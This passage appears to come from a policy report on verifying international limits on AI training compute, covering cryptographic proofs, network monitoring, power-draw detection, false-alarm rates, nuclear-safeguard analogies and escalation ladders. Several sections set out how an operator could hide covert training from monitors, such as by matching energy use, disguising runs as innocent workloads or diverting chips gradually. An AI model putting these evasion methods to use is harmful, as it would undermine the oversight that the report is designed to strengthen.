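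*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test a finished model. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model did on them without revealing the model itself. For the main calculations, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. But leading models are much larger, and the proof doesn't cover how much compute went into training.

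Proving a whole training run is far slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Even a perfect proof would apply only to the records the developer supplied, so a monitor would still need to look for undeclared chips.

Sealed hardware is another option. Some chips have a protected area that runs an agreed program and signs the result while keeping the data hidden from the inspector. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged this suitable for checks on a single chip but not for a full training run at a leading company. The method also requires everyone to trust the chip's maker, which would be hard for a Chinese inspector when the chip is American.

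Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system in which rivals don't have to trust the same chip:

1. Devices on the network cables of a group of AI chips calculate hashes of all the traffic that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The owner keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and records which job each part belonged to.
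3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. Inside the owner's building, separate computers trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party compare the stored traffic with those hashes and rerun the jobs.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the building.

The owner receives a copy of everything the devices and computers send out, so it can check that nothing else leaves. Glass fibres make the copy, and both sides can examine them under a microscope. Chips are much harder to examine, because an attacker can sabotage one by changing the impurities in its silicon, and that change is almost impossible to see. As with sampling chips, about 300 random checks of a developer's records would probably expose it if it had falsified 1% of them.

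Some of the parts already exist, since stock exchanges copy and timestamp their network traffic in a similar way. But Cankaya calls the proposal a working draft. It is still unclear whether the fibre splitters will work on the fastest connections inside a data centre, how to send an alarm that neither side can block, and how to tell cheating from a broken machine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device to record the traffic.

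Electricity readings reveal less about a developer's work, but they are weaker evidence. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an operator could run without the readings ruling it out. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machines' declared capacity, and an operator that deliberately matched its energy use could hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and faced the most restricted operator. If these shares applied to the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten weeks at 41% and 16 months at 5.9%. But to rerun the work, the verifier, or a secure computer it trusts, needs access to the model and data the developer wants to protect.

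| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor reads the job records | Training totals and how the company used its chips | Usable now, but the auditor sees the secrets |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model | Its score on tests the auditor chose | Prototype, for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run | How the developer trained the model | Far too slow |
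| Protected area on a chip | That the chip ran an agreed program | Suitable for single chips, not for the largest runs |
| Network devices with checks on site | Which jobs a group of chips ran | Designs and some existing parts |
| Electricity readings alone | A rough limit on hidden work | Measured on A100 chips; weak against a determined cheat |

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers instead of warheads, whose designs are secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check confidentially whether rules are being followed. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most methods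 needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often substitute for them. For example, inspectors could confirm, without looking at any code, that the cables leaving a group of chips are too slow for it to join a larger training run. So a monitor that has to start work soon will depend mainly on people who have promised to keep secrets.

### Privacy, trade secrets and competition law

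Job records and network traffic can contain customers' private questions, medical details and business plans. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that checking an AI system may itself expose such data. European data protection law requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. An auditor measuring compute usually needs the number of chips, the hours and the type of job, so a company can remove customers' text before handing over its records.

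The law protects a company's trade secrets only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Publishing a training plan ends that protection, but sharing the plan with an intermediary under a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't.

Competition law can also forbid companies from exchanging information, even if they never agree to slow down. If rivals know each other's future capacity and launch dates, they can stop competing without an explicit deal. Using an intermediary doesn't automatically solve this. In 1992 the European Commission banned a scheme in which the main tractor makers in Britain shared detailed sales figures through their trade association. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998, even though the companies hadn't exchanged prices.

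American guidance used to describe a safer kind of exchange, in which an independent party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none supplied more than a quarter of any total. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, but its conditions were the usual safeguards, and AI monitoring fits them poorly. There are few leading developers, and one of them could easily have more than a quarter of the compute. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. A developer deciding whether to slow down also needs to know what a particular rival is doing now, while competition lawyers want old figures that don't identify anyone.

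A law that requires companies to report to a regulator would lower their risk of breaking competition law, which mainly concerns what companies choose to do together. The regulator or an intermediary could then publish only whether each company had complied. Without such a law, American companies could ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge their plan to share information. They would need to explain why each piece of information is necessary for safety, and keep prices, customers and product plans out of the exchange.

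### Trading some secrets for restraint

A leader could also give away some of its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology.

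In the proposed AI version, the laggard stops its own research towards the most powerful systems. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one that it has already tested, so the laggard advances but the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. The leader gains a safe lead, the laggard gets technology without paying to develop it, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

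Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing works. The leader would pull further ahead every year until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise.

The bargain fails if the gap between the leader and the laggard is too small or too large. In one of the paper's examples, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has too little to fear and stops sharing. When the harm from losing the race is only a quarter as large, the leader won't share at any gap. And if each small advance is profitable enough, both sides race whatever the gap.

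Stafford and Trager also test whether the bargain holds when monitoring is poor. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, though an accident would expose it. The bargain can still hold if the final breakthrough is far away or accidents are likely or damaging, because secret research then isn't worth the expense and risk. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell that from cheating. In each version, only one side is unable to see what the other is doing, and the bargain holds only for some parameter values. In practice, a large secret project would need many chips and staff, so a compute monitor that missed small projects might still be good enough.

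The nuclear example is encouraging but not conclusive. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, but alliances also helped keep the number low. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one. The leader would have to find knowledge that is valuable enough to persuade a laggard not to race but of little use if the laggard races anyway.

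## Turning observations into a warning

Even a monitor with good access sees only signs, such as chips that stop responding, a hot roof or a regular pattern in a site's power use. Any of these can have an innocent cause. Before raising an alarm, the monitor has to work out how unusual the sign is, how likely it is to come from a forbidden training run, and how much time remains to stop one.

### From a reading to an alarm

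Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips, each due to respond to a location check every week. The monitor first has to establish how many normally fail to respond. In this example, about 200 fail in a typical week, mostly because of repairs. If chips failed independently, the number would stay between about 173 and 227 in 95% of weeks. But one broken network switch can cut off hundreds of chips at once, so the monitor should take the normal range from the site's records instead of a formula. Here, the records show a range of 150 to 300.

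The monitor then defines a departure, for example more than 300 silent chips for two weeks running. It also needs a definition that catches slow losses. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary separates "abrupt" diversion of nuclear material from "protracted" diversion, in which a state removes a little at a time. Suppose a reseller diverts 1,000 chips a month and the monitor's monthly count has a margin of error of 3,000. The loss in any single month is too small to detect. But if the errors are independent, the margin on a running total grows only with the square root of the number of months, so the total loss exceeds the margin after nine months.

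Deciding how large a departure should trigger an alarm is partly a political choice. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check whether tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or underground nuclear tests, and the Soviets offered three. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The threshold for a compute monitor also depends on how many alarms its limited number of inspectors can investigate. If they can investigate 20 a year, a threshold that produces 100 is too low.

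Once a reading crosses the threshold, the monitor looks for a second source that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the least demanding steps, first asking for clarification and then conducting a focused investigation.

The monitor should state its confidence in the reading separately from its confidence in the explanation. "About 900 chips have sent no signal since 3 March, and there is a one-in-four chance that someone has removed them" is more useful than "high alert". The warning should also give the earliest date the chips could finish a dangerous training run.

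Finally, before it investigates, the monitor should record what would cancel the alarm, so that nobody later accepts a weak excuse under pressure or maintains an alarm that has been disproved. In this example, finding the missing serial numbers in the repair store would cancel it. If inspectors were refused access to the store, the alarm would stand, and the IAEA lists denial of access as a possible anomaly in itself.

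The same steps look different for each kind of movement. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Step | Chips diverted | Site built or expanded without notice | Chips switched to another use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | Usual number of silent chips and usual gaps in sales records | Declared buildings, with their usual power use and heat | Usual mix of jobs and daily cycle of traffic |
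| Departure | More chips missing than usual | New halls, cooling or power lines that no declaration covers | Traffic falls while power use stays high, or a training rhythm appears |
| Threshold | 1,000 chips missing for two weeks | Enough power for 5,000 chips (7 megawatts) | 8,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in a year |
| Second source | Customs data or an inspection | Permits, grid requests or a visit | Job records or an evaluator inside the company |
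| What cancels the alarm | Inspectors find the chips | Inspectors find no AI chips and no plans to install any | Records account for nearly all the chips' time |

A monitor that spots an unannounced building has time to gather more evidence, because construction takes months. But diverted chips may already be running somewhere else when the monitor notices they are missing, so it should ask about them at once.

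Scher and Thiergart describe how an owner could cancel an alarm about a change of use by showing that its chips have too few unexplained hours left for a forbidden run. Forty thousand chips provide 3.6 million chip-days in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million. If the owner can prove what the chips did for 90% of the time, only 360,000 chip-days remain unexplained, an eighth of what the run needs. But ten such sites together would have enough unexplained time for the run, so the monitor has to add up that time across sites.

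### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks 200 sites every week, and its check flags an innocent site 1% of the time. That makes 10,400 checks and about 104 false alarms a year. Suppose also that one real diversion occurs each year and the check catches it 80% of the time. On average, less than 1% of alarms would be real (0.8 of 104.8 a year).

The monitor could run an independent second check on every alarm. If that check confirms 2% of the false alarms and 80% of the real ones, about 2.1 false alarms and 0.64 real ones remain. The share of real alarms rises to 24%, but the chance of catching the diversion falls from 80% to 64%.

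A stricter threshold for the first check would also remove false alarms, but it would miss many more guilty sites. The table assumes that readings from innocent and guilty sites follow bell curves of equal width.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the diversion | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% false alarms | 520 | 94% | 0.2% |
| One check, 1% | 104 | 80% | 0.8% |
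| One check, 0.1% | 10 | 53% | 5% |
| One check, 0.01% | 1 | 29% | 22% |
| The 1% check, then a second check | 2 | 64% | 24% |

The monitor would have to miss most diversions for roughly one in four of its alarms to be real if it used a single check. With two checks, it catches almost two thirds of diversions at the same alarm accuracy.

These shares depend on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. If a diversion occurs once in ten years, only 3% of alarms that pass both checks are real, compared with 75% if ten occur each year. The monitor should therefore publish the rate it assumes along with its confidence.

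A monitor that reads a meter continuously can also let evidence build up over time. The method of Kimpson and colleagues for finding a training rhythm in power use examines five minutes at a time. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag each site almost three times a day. They therefore compare each reading with 5,000 readings from innocent activity. If a fraction p of the innocent readings look at least as suspicious, the evidence so far is multiplied by

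1 / (2√p).

A reading in the most suspicious 1% multiplies the running product by 5, while a middling one multiplies it by about 0.7. The method raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which takes five such suspicious readings in a row. In 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run, the method raised three false alarms.

That is much better, but starting a fresh test every day at each of 200 sites, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, would still produce about 73 false alarms a year. The monitor can't avoid them by running one endless test at each site, because a long innocent period would push the product so close to zero that a later training run would take a long time to raise it again.

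### When two checks share a cause

The 24% figure rests on the assumption that whatever causes a false alarm in the first check has no effect on the second. Suppose the first check looks for a training rhythm in power use and the second for a fall in customer traffic. Kimpson and colleagues note that bulk jobs, such as testing a model on a huge set of questions, may produce a training-like rhythm. If the owner runs them at night, when customers are asleep, traffic is low too, and both checks wrongly flag the site.

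If 10% of the false alarms have a shared cause like this, about 12 a year pass both checks instead of 2, and the share of passing alarms that are real falls from 24% to 5%. If half have a shared cause, it falls to 1.2%, and the second check adds almost nothing. Documents can have the same problem. A customs record and a company's sales ledger may agree only because somebody copied both from the same false invoice.

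Two checks can also miss the same diversions. A monitor that raises an alarm when either check flags a site catches 96% of diversions if the misses are independent. If the same disguise defeats both checks, it catches only 80% and still gets about 310 false alarms a year.

The monitor can follow up its false alarms to test whether its checks share a cause of error. If the second check confirmed 12% of them instead of the expected 2%, the checks aren't independent. The monitor can also keep a list of innocent patterns at each site. Kimpson and colleagues compare this to searches for gravitational waves, where physicists discard signals that match known noise from their instruments. But an operator that knows the list can disguise its training as one of them.

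### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. How early it must come depends on breakout time, the time a cheater needs to reach a dangerous capability.

Nuclear inspectors begin with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. They then estimate the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. The IAEA's timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

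| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals can be longer for a state once the IAEA has concluded that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

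A state could finish its bomb parts weeks before the one-month goal in the first row runs out. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimates that American workers made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he thinks a conversion time of 7–10 days is reasonable. He also finds a month far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency to report through its board to the UN Security Council. Faster inspections alone therefore can't provide enough time for such material, and the only solution is to keep states from holding it in a form so close to a bomb.

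*AI Breakout Time* applies this idea to AI. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges to keep it at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes limiting models and chips to keep dangerous AI two to three years away, in the hope that at least a year would remain even if that estimate were badly wrong. Allowing a strong model but few chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model and twice as many chips.

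The principle is sound, but the numbers are guesses. The essay's author thinks AI is only one or two years from improving itself without human help, and would therefore destroy some existing models. Few developers would agree to that based on what the author calls a "gut instinct".

The IAEA also has to choose how reliable its checks should be. For accounting checks, it uses a detection probability of 90% where it wants a high one and 20% where a low one is enough, and it usually sets the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. At a 5% rate, an inspector who checks the accounts of 200 plants once a year would get ten false alarms a year, while weekly checks of 200 data centres would produce 520. Frequent checks therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate. Faster detection may also reduce sensitivity, and *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) found a broad range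 of opinion about which matters more.

### Two hidden clusters

Suppose two actors each secretly start a training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, the run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips and about 450 days on 20,000. Suppose also that the monitor takes 45 days to detect a run and 30 more to confirm it, and that governments then take 45 days to respond, for a total of 120 days. The larger cluster will have finished a month before governments can act, and its owner can copy the model elsewhere. The smaller one will have completed just over a quarter of its run. With a 120-day delay, governments can stop the run in time only on clusters with fewer than 75,000 chips.

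Size also makes a cluster easier to find before it starts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the larger cluster needs 140 megawatts and the smaller one needs 28. If the monitor notices the larger building six months before it opens, governments have time to act after all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but nobody can fully rule it out. It traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and expects further work to leave about a million unexplained, which would be enough for ten of the larger clusters.

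The same figures show how often a monitor needs to check clusters it already knows about. If confirmation and response take 75 days, the interval between checks can't be longer than the training time minus 75 days, because a run may begin just after a check.

| Chips | Training time | Longest interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 days | 15 days |
| 50,000 | 180 days | 105 days |
| 20,000 | 450 days | 375 days |

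These intervals assume that every check succeeds. If each check catches a run only 80% of the time, the monitor needs two independent checks within the interval to have a 96% chance of catching it.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms shorten all these times. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Seferis and Fist cite, then a year from now the 100,000 chips would need 30 days to train an equally capable model, and the 20,000 chips would need 150. After about 14 months, the smaller cluster would need less than 120 days, and governments could no longer stop its training run in time either.

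An actor with 20,000 hidden chips could exploit this by waiting. If it started now, it would train for 450 days. If it waited 440 days for others to publish better methods, it could train an equally capable model in about 120 days. It would finish about 110 days later, but the monitor would have far less time to notice the run. A monitor therefore can't rely on signs of training alone. It also has to find the chips while they are idle, when they give off little heat and don't respond to queries.

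Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also uses a rate of about three times a year and puts the longest sensible training run at about four and a half months. A 120-day delay would leave little more than two weeks of a run that long.

Legal limits expressed in FLOP have the same weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10^22. The limits are low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months.

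At that rate, the limit would have to fall by about 9% every month to keep the permitted capability constant. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limits and would also restrict research on better algorithms, which should slow the decline if the restrictions work. Baker and colleagues also recommend reviewing thresholds periodically. The IAEA's 2022 glossary has the same significant quantities for nuclear material as the 2001 edition. Critics such as Cochran have long considered some of them about eight times too high, but the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs doesn't fall by two thirds each year, as the compute limit would have to.

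A monitor could define its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could complete a dangerous run within a year. For 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, that is about 25,000 chips today. At the same rate of progress, the number would fall to 8,200 in a year and 2,700 in two, by which time many ordinary businesses would have more chips than that. If the number of sites to check rose from 200 to 2,000, the false alarms that pass both checks would rise from 2 to 21 a year. Lowering the threshold keeps sites capable of a dangerous run under monitoring, but makes each alarm less credible unless the checks improve.

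### Chips that are already in place

If a developer switches 100,000 declared chips from serving customers to a forbidden training run, no shipment or construction gives the monitor early warning.

Uranium enrichment plants pose a similar problem. A state can take over a declared plant that makes reactor fuel and reconfigure it to make bomb material. Cochran quotes an analysis by Marvin Miller, who found that centrifuge plants typically reach full production within hours of such a change, while older gaseous diffusion plants needed months. Inspectors at a centrifuge plant may have very little time between the first visible change and the first bomb-grade uranium.

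Meters inside a declared site can make up for some of the lost warning. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method that accumulates evidence over time flagged 44% of the best-disguised training runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. If detection takes one day instead of 45, the total delay falls from 120 days to 76, and governments can stop the 90-day run with two weeks to spare. Customers may provide a second source of warning, because a service that suddenly loses 100,000 chips is likely to slow down or limit use.

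Those two weeks disappear if the developer continues training an existing model instead of starting a new one. Suppose the rules allow training up to 10^26 FLOP and the developer has a model already at that limit. The developer then needs only another 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 61 days. The monitor should therefore set its deadline according to the models each developer already has, as the IAEA does when it asks for faster detection of plutonium than of natural uranium.

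Some data centres may install batteries to smooth their power use for the sake of the grid, which can unintentionally hide the training rhythm from a meter at the site's entrance. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

Meters would help little if the chips ran AI agents that do AI research, because that work looks much like serving customers. The drop in outside traffic might be the only physical sign, and a developer could make the drop look like a slow loss of business by diverting its chips gradually. The monitor would then need job records or an evaluator inside the company to detect the change.

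## Linking a warning to a preventive response

If governments wait for an alarm before discussing their options, the training run may finish before they act. In the earlier example of two hidden clusters, they took 45 days to respond, and the larger cluster finished its run before then. Governments could save most of that time by agreeing in advance what evidence justifies each step and who can order it.

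### From a private question to sanctions

Suppose a step taken in response to a warning does an amount of good b if there is a breach and an amount of harm c if there is none. The step is worth taking when the chance of a breach is above c/(b + c). If an inspection does twice as much good when the owner is guilty as it does harm when the owner is innocent, it is worth carrying out when the chance of a breach is above one in three. If a penalty does nine times as much harm when imposed in error as it does good when deserved, the chance must be above 90%.

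The table shows one possible sequence. The deadlines for answering a query and admitting inspectors come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the other numbers are examples.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | An alarm that has passed a second check | The monitor's duty officer | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Close the file |
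| Data request | No explanation, or one that nobody has verified | The monitor's technical staff | 3 days | Delete the records |
| Consultation | Records that contradict the explanation | The monitor and the governments concerned | 4 days | Agree on an explanation |
| Short-notice inspection | At least a one-in-three chance of a breach | A panel on which the suspect has no veto | 24 hours' notice, 2 days on site | Withdraw the inspectors and clear the owner |
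| Temporary halt | A breach is more likely than not | The host government, under a rule agreed in advance | 2 days to impose | Expires after 30 days unless renewed |
| Withdrawal of chips or cloud access | Near-certainty (about 90%) | Governments that license exports; suppliers carry it out | Hours for cloud access, days for deliveries, weeks for installed chips | Restore in stages after clean inspections |
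| Sanctions | Proof of who was responsible, in a form governments can publish | Governments or the UN Security Council | Weeks to months | Lift them when the target meets written conditions |

If every step up to the halt takes its full allotted time, the halt comes 17 days after the alarm. If detection takes 45 days, the monitor could stop a run on day 62, four weeks before 100,000 chips at a known site would finish it. If an owner refuses a step, the next one should begin immediately, because otherwise a guilty owner could gain time by saying nothing.

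A halt to training does little permanent damage, because developers save copies of a model throughout a run and can later resume from the last one. But at $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days costs $144 million, so the rules should specify who compensates an innocent owner. The halt can also exempt chips that serve customers.

Cloud companies can suspend an account within hours and restore it just as quickly. Taking back installed chips requires someone to enter the building and remove them. Stopping new deliveries is easier, but it won't interrupt anything running on chips the owner already has. Sanctions are slower still, so they mainly deter the next violation.

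### One alarm with two endings

Suppose a cloud company has 40,000 chips at a declared site. On 1 March, 12,000 of them stop responding to location checks, and the site's power use falls by 17 megawatts. The owner may have switched the machines off for repairs, or someone may have moved them off the site. Either would explain both the missed checks and the drop in power, so the power data does little to show which happened.

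On 15 March the monitor raises an alarm and puts the chance of a diversion at one in four. It calculates that 12,000 chips would need about eight months to complete 10^26 FLOP. It also records that it will cancel the alarm if the chips respond from the site again or inspectors find them there.

The duty officer asks the company privately what happened. On 20 March the company explains that its cooling pumps failed and that it shut down one hall to replace them. The monitor asks for the maintenance records and contacts the supplier named on the invoice.

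In the innocent version, the supplier confirms the sale on 22 March. If a supplier is six times as likely to confirm a true story as a false one, the chance of a diversion falls from 25% to about 5%. Three days later the hall reopens, and nearly all the chips respond to a server next door within a fraction of a millisecond. The monitor cancels the alarm, as it said it would. No rival has heard about the alarm, and the company has lost a few hours of staff time.

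In the version where the company has diverted the machines, the supplier says it has never dealt with the company. If that answer is nine times as likely when the company's story is false, the chance of a diversion rises to 75%. The monitor begins a consultation with the governments concerned. The company now says it lent the machines to a subsidiary, but can't say where they are. Inspectors enter the site on 28 March and find dummy servers and none of the 12,000 serial numbers.

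The inspectors have confirmed the diversion, but someone must find the chips before anyone can halt them. Shutting down the company's other 28,000 chips wouldn't stop a run somewhere else. The monitor finds in customs data that a reseller sent servers to a neighbouring country in early March. A new building there has begun to draw 17 megawatts. The neighbouring government admits inspectors, who find the chips on 12 April, and the government orders a halt two days later. If the chips started running on 1 April, they have done about 5% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

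Manufacturers then stop deliveries to the company and the reseller. Other cloud companies suspend both firms' accounts so they can't continue the run on rented chips. Deliveries to the company can resume in stages after it returns the chips and passes six months of inspections. Sanctions on the reseller follow in the summer, once prosecutors have evidence they can publish.

This ending depends on the neighbouring government's cooperation. If that government had refused to admit inspectors, the company's offence would have become a dispute between states.

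### Automatic triggers and human judgement

A computer could start some of these steps automatically, which would save time and prevent officials from ignoring an inconvenient alarm. Two nuclear false alarms show the danger of automating too much.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack. Data from a test had got into the live warning system. The alarm ended within minutes, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to President Carter to complain about it.

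On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Petrov didn't control any weapons, so reporting an attack wouldn't by itself have started a war, but it would have left his superiors only minutes to decide how to respond.

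In both cases, people looked for a source that didn't share the first one's error. Petrov also asked whether the supposed attack made sense as a plan, which a fixed threshold can't do. Human judgement worked in these two cases, but it failed in July 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was diving towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing.

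An AI monitor usually has days rather than minutes to respond, so it has much less reason to automate a forceful response. Private queries and data requests can be automatic because they do little harm to an innocent owner. Halts, withdrawals and sanctions should require a decision by named officials who have seen the evidence and know how likely the alarm is to be true. Halts should still expire automatically, so that officials can't leave a mistaken one in place by doing nothing.

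Inspections could go ahead unless enough governments object. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, which makes it hard for a suspect's allies to block it. However, no member has ever demanded one, and a quick procedure doesn't help if governments are unwilling to start it.

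A precaution that seems harmless can alarm a rival, as the planes that took off during the 1979 false alarm could have. In an AI race, speeding up one's own training as soon as a warning arrives would be a similar mistake. If the warning is false but the rival sees this before the error is found, it may speed up too.

### Exchanging warnings without a cap

Daley's proposal, published by *War on the Rocks* in August 2026, would have the United States and China declare every training run above an agreed size before it starts. They could train models of any size if they declared the runs and allowed monitoring. Only an undeclared run would be a breach, and the two countries would agree in advance on the consequences, which could include closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

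Daley thinks this could work if neither country expects a small lead to last and if a late discovery would set off an expensive emergency response. Suppose a country gains 6 by hiding a run, but has a 70% chance of its rival finding out late and responding with a crash programme that leaves the first country 10 worse off. Hiding is then worth 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the country would rather declare. If the run could produce a lasting monopoly worth 20, hiding would be worth 13.

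Daley accepts that the leader may therefore refuse to take part, and he doesn't claim that monitoring can create a shared interest where there is none. The US government may already think like the leader in the second case. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying in November that the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead".

A second objection is that news of a rival's large run could speed up a close race, but it could also reassure a government that had imagined something worse.

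The proposal's most serious limitation is that a dangerous run is lawful once its owner declares it. A rival could use the notice to strengthen its computer defences or ask for talks, but couldn't demand a halt. The proposal therefore protects against surprise much better than against a disaster caused by a declared run.

Opponents could also keep raising the standard of proof. Daley points out that critics of a nuclear test ban stressed the conditions that would most favour a cheat, such as a huge underground cavity that could muffle an explosion. These cavities were a real problem, but they would have been difficult to build in secret. He suggests that experts from both countries test the monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the test ban over two decades, but AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

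### An agreement with limits, inspections and force

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. Their November 2025 draft combines the warning system with the low limits on training described earlier. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s would need almost five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the ban begins.

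A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A country with a concern would first ask the suspected country to explain. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the violating country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

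Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. That is plenty if two false alarms a year pass both checks, as in the example with 200 sites. With 2,000 sites in one country, the 21 false alarms would use up the allowance before inspectors investigated any real diversion.

The draft's greatest weakness is that the council must approve each inspection unanimously. Since the United States and China are its only initial members, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep gathering intelligence independently, and the agency running the agreement would have to share everything it learned with them, but this intelligence wouldn't give inspectors access to a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for approving inspections would need changing to work for a council of two, for example by letting inspections go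 ahead unless both members objected.

As a last resort, a country with "credible evidence" could sabotage, seize or bomb another's AI hardware. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

Critics can object that this gives powerful countries a legal excuse for war. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack programmes they fear, so written limits are better than none, and that a clear threat deters cheating. The council would also review each attack. But every member must agree to its decisions, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The limits on force would therefore protect other countries least against attacks by these two.

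The draft also leaves most chips in place, so a country that openly broke the rules could move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which might put a dangerous project a decade or more away. They chose instead to keep existing AI services running and rely on monitoring and the will to enforce the rules. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It might not comply, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

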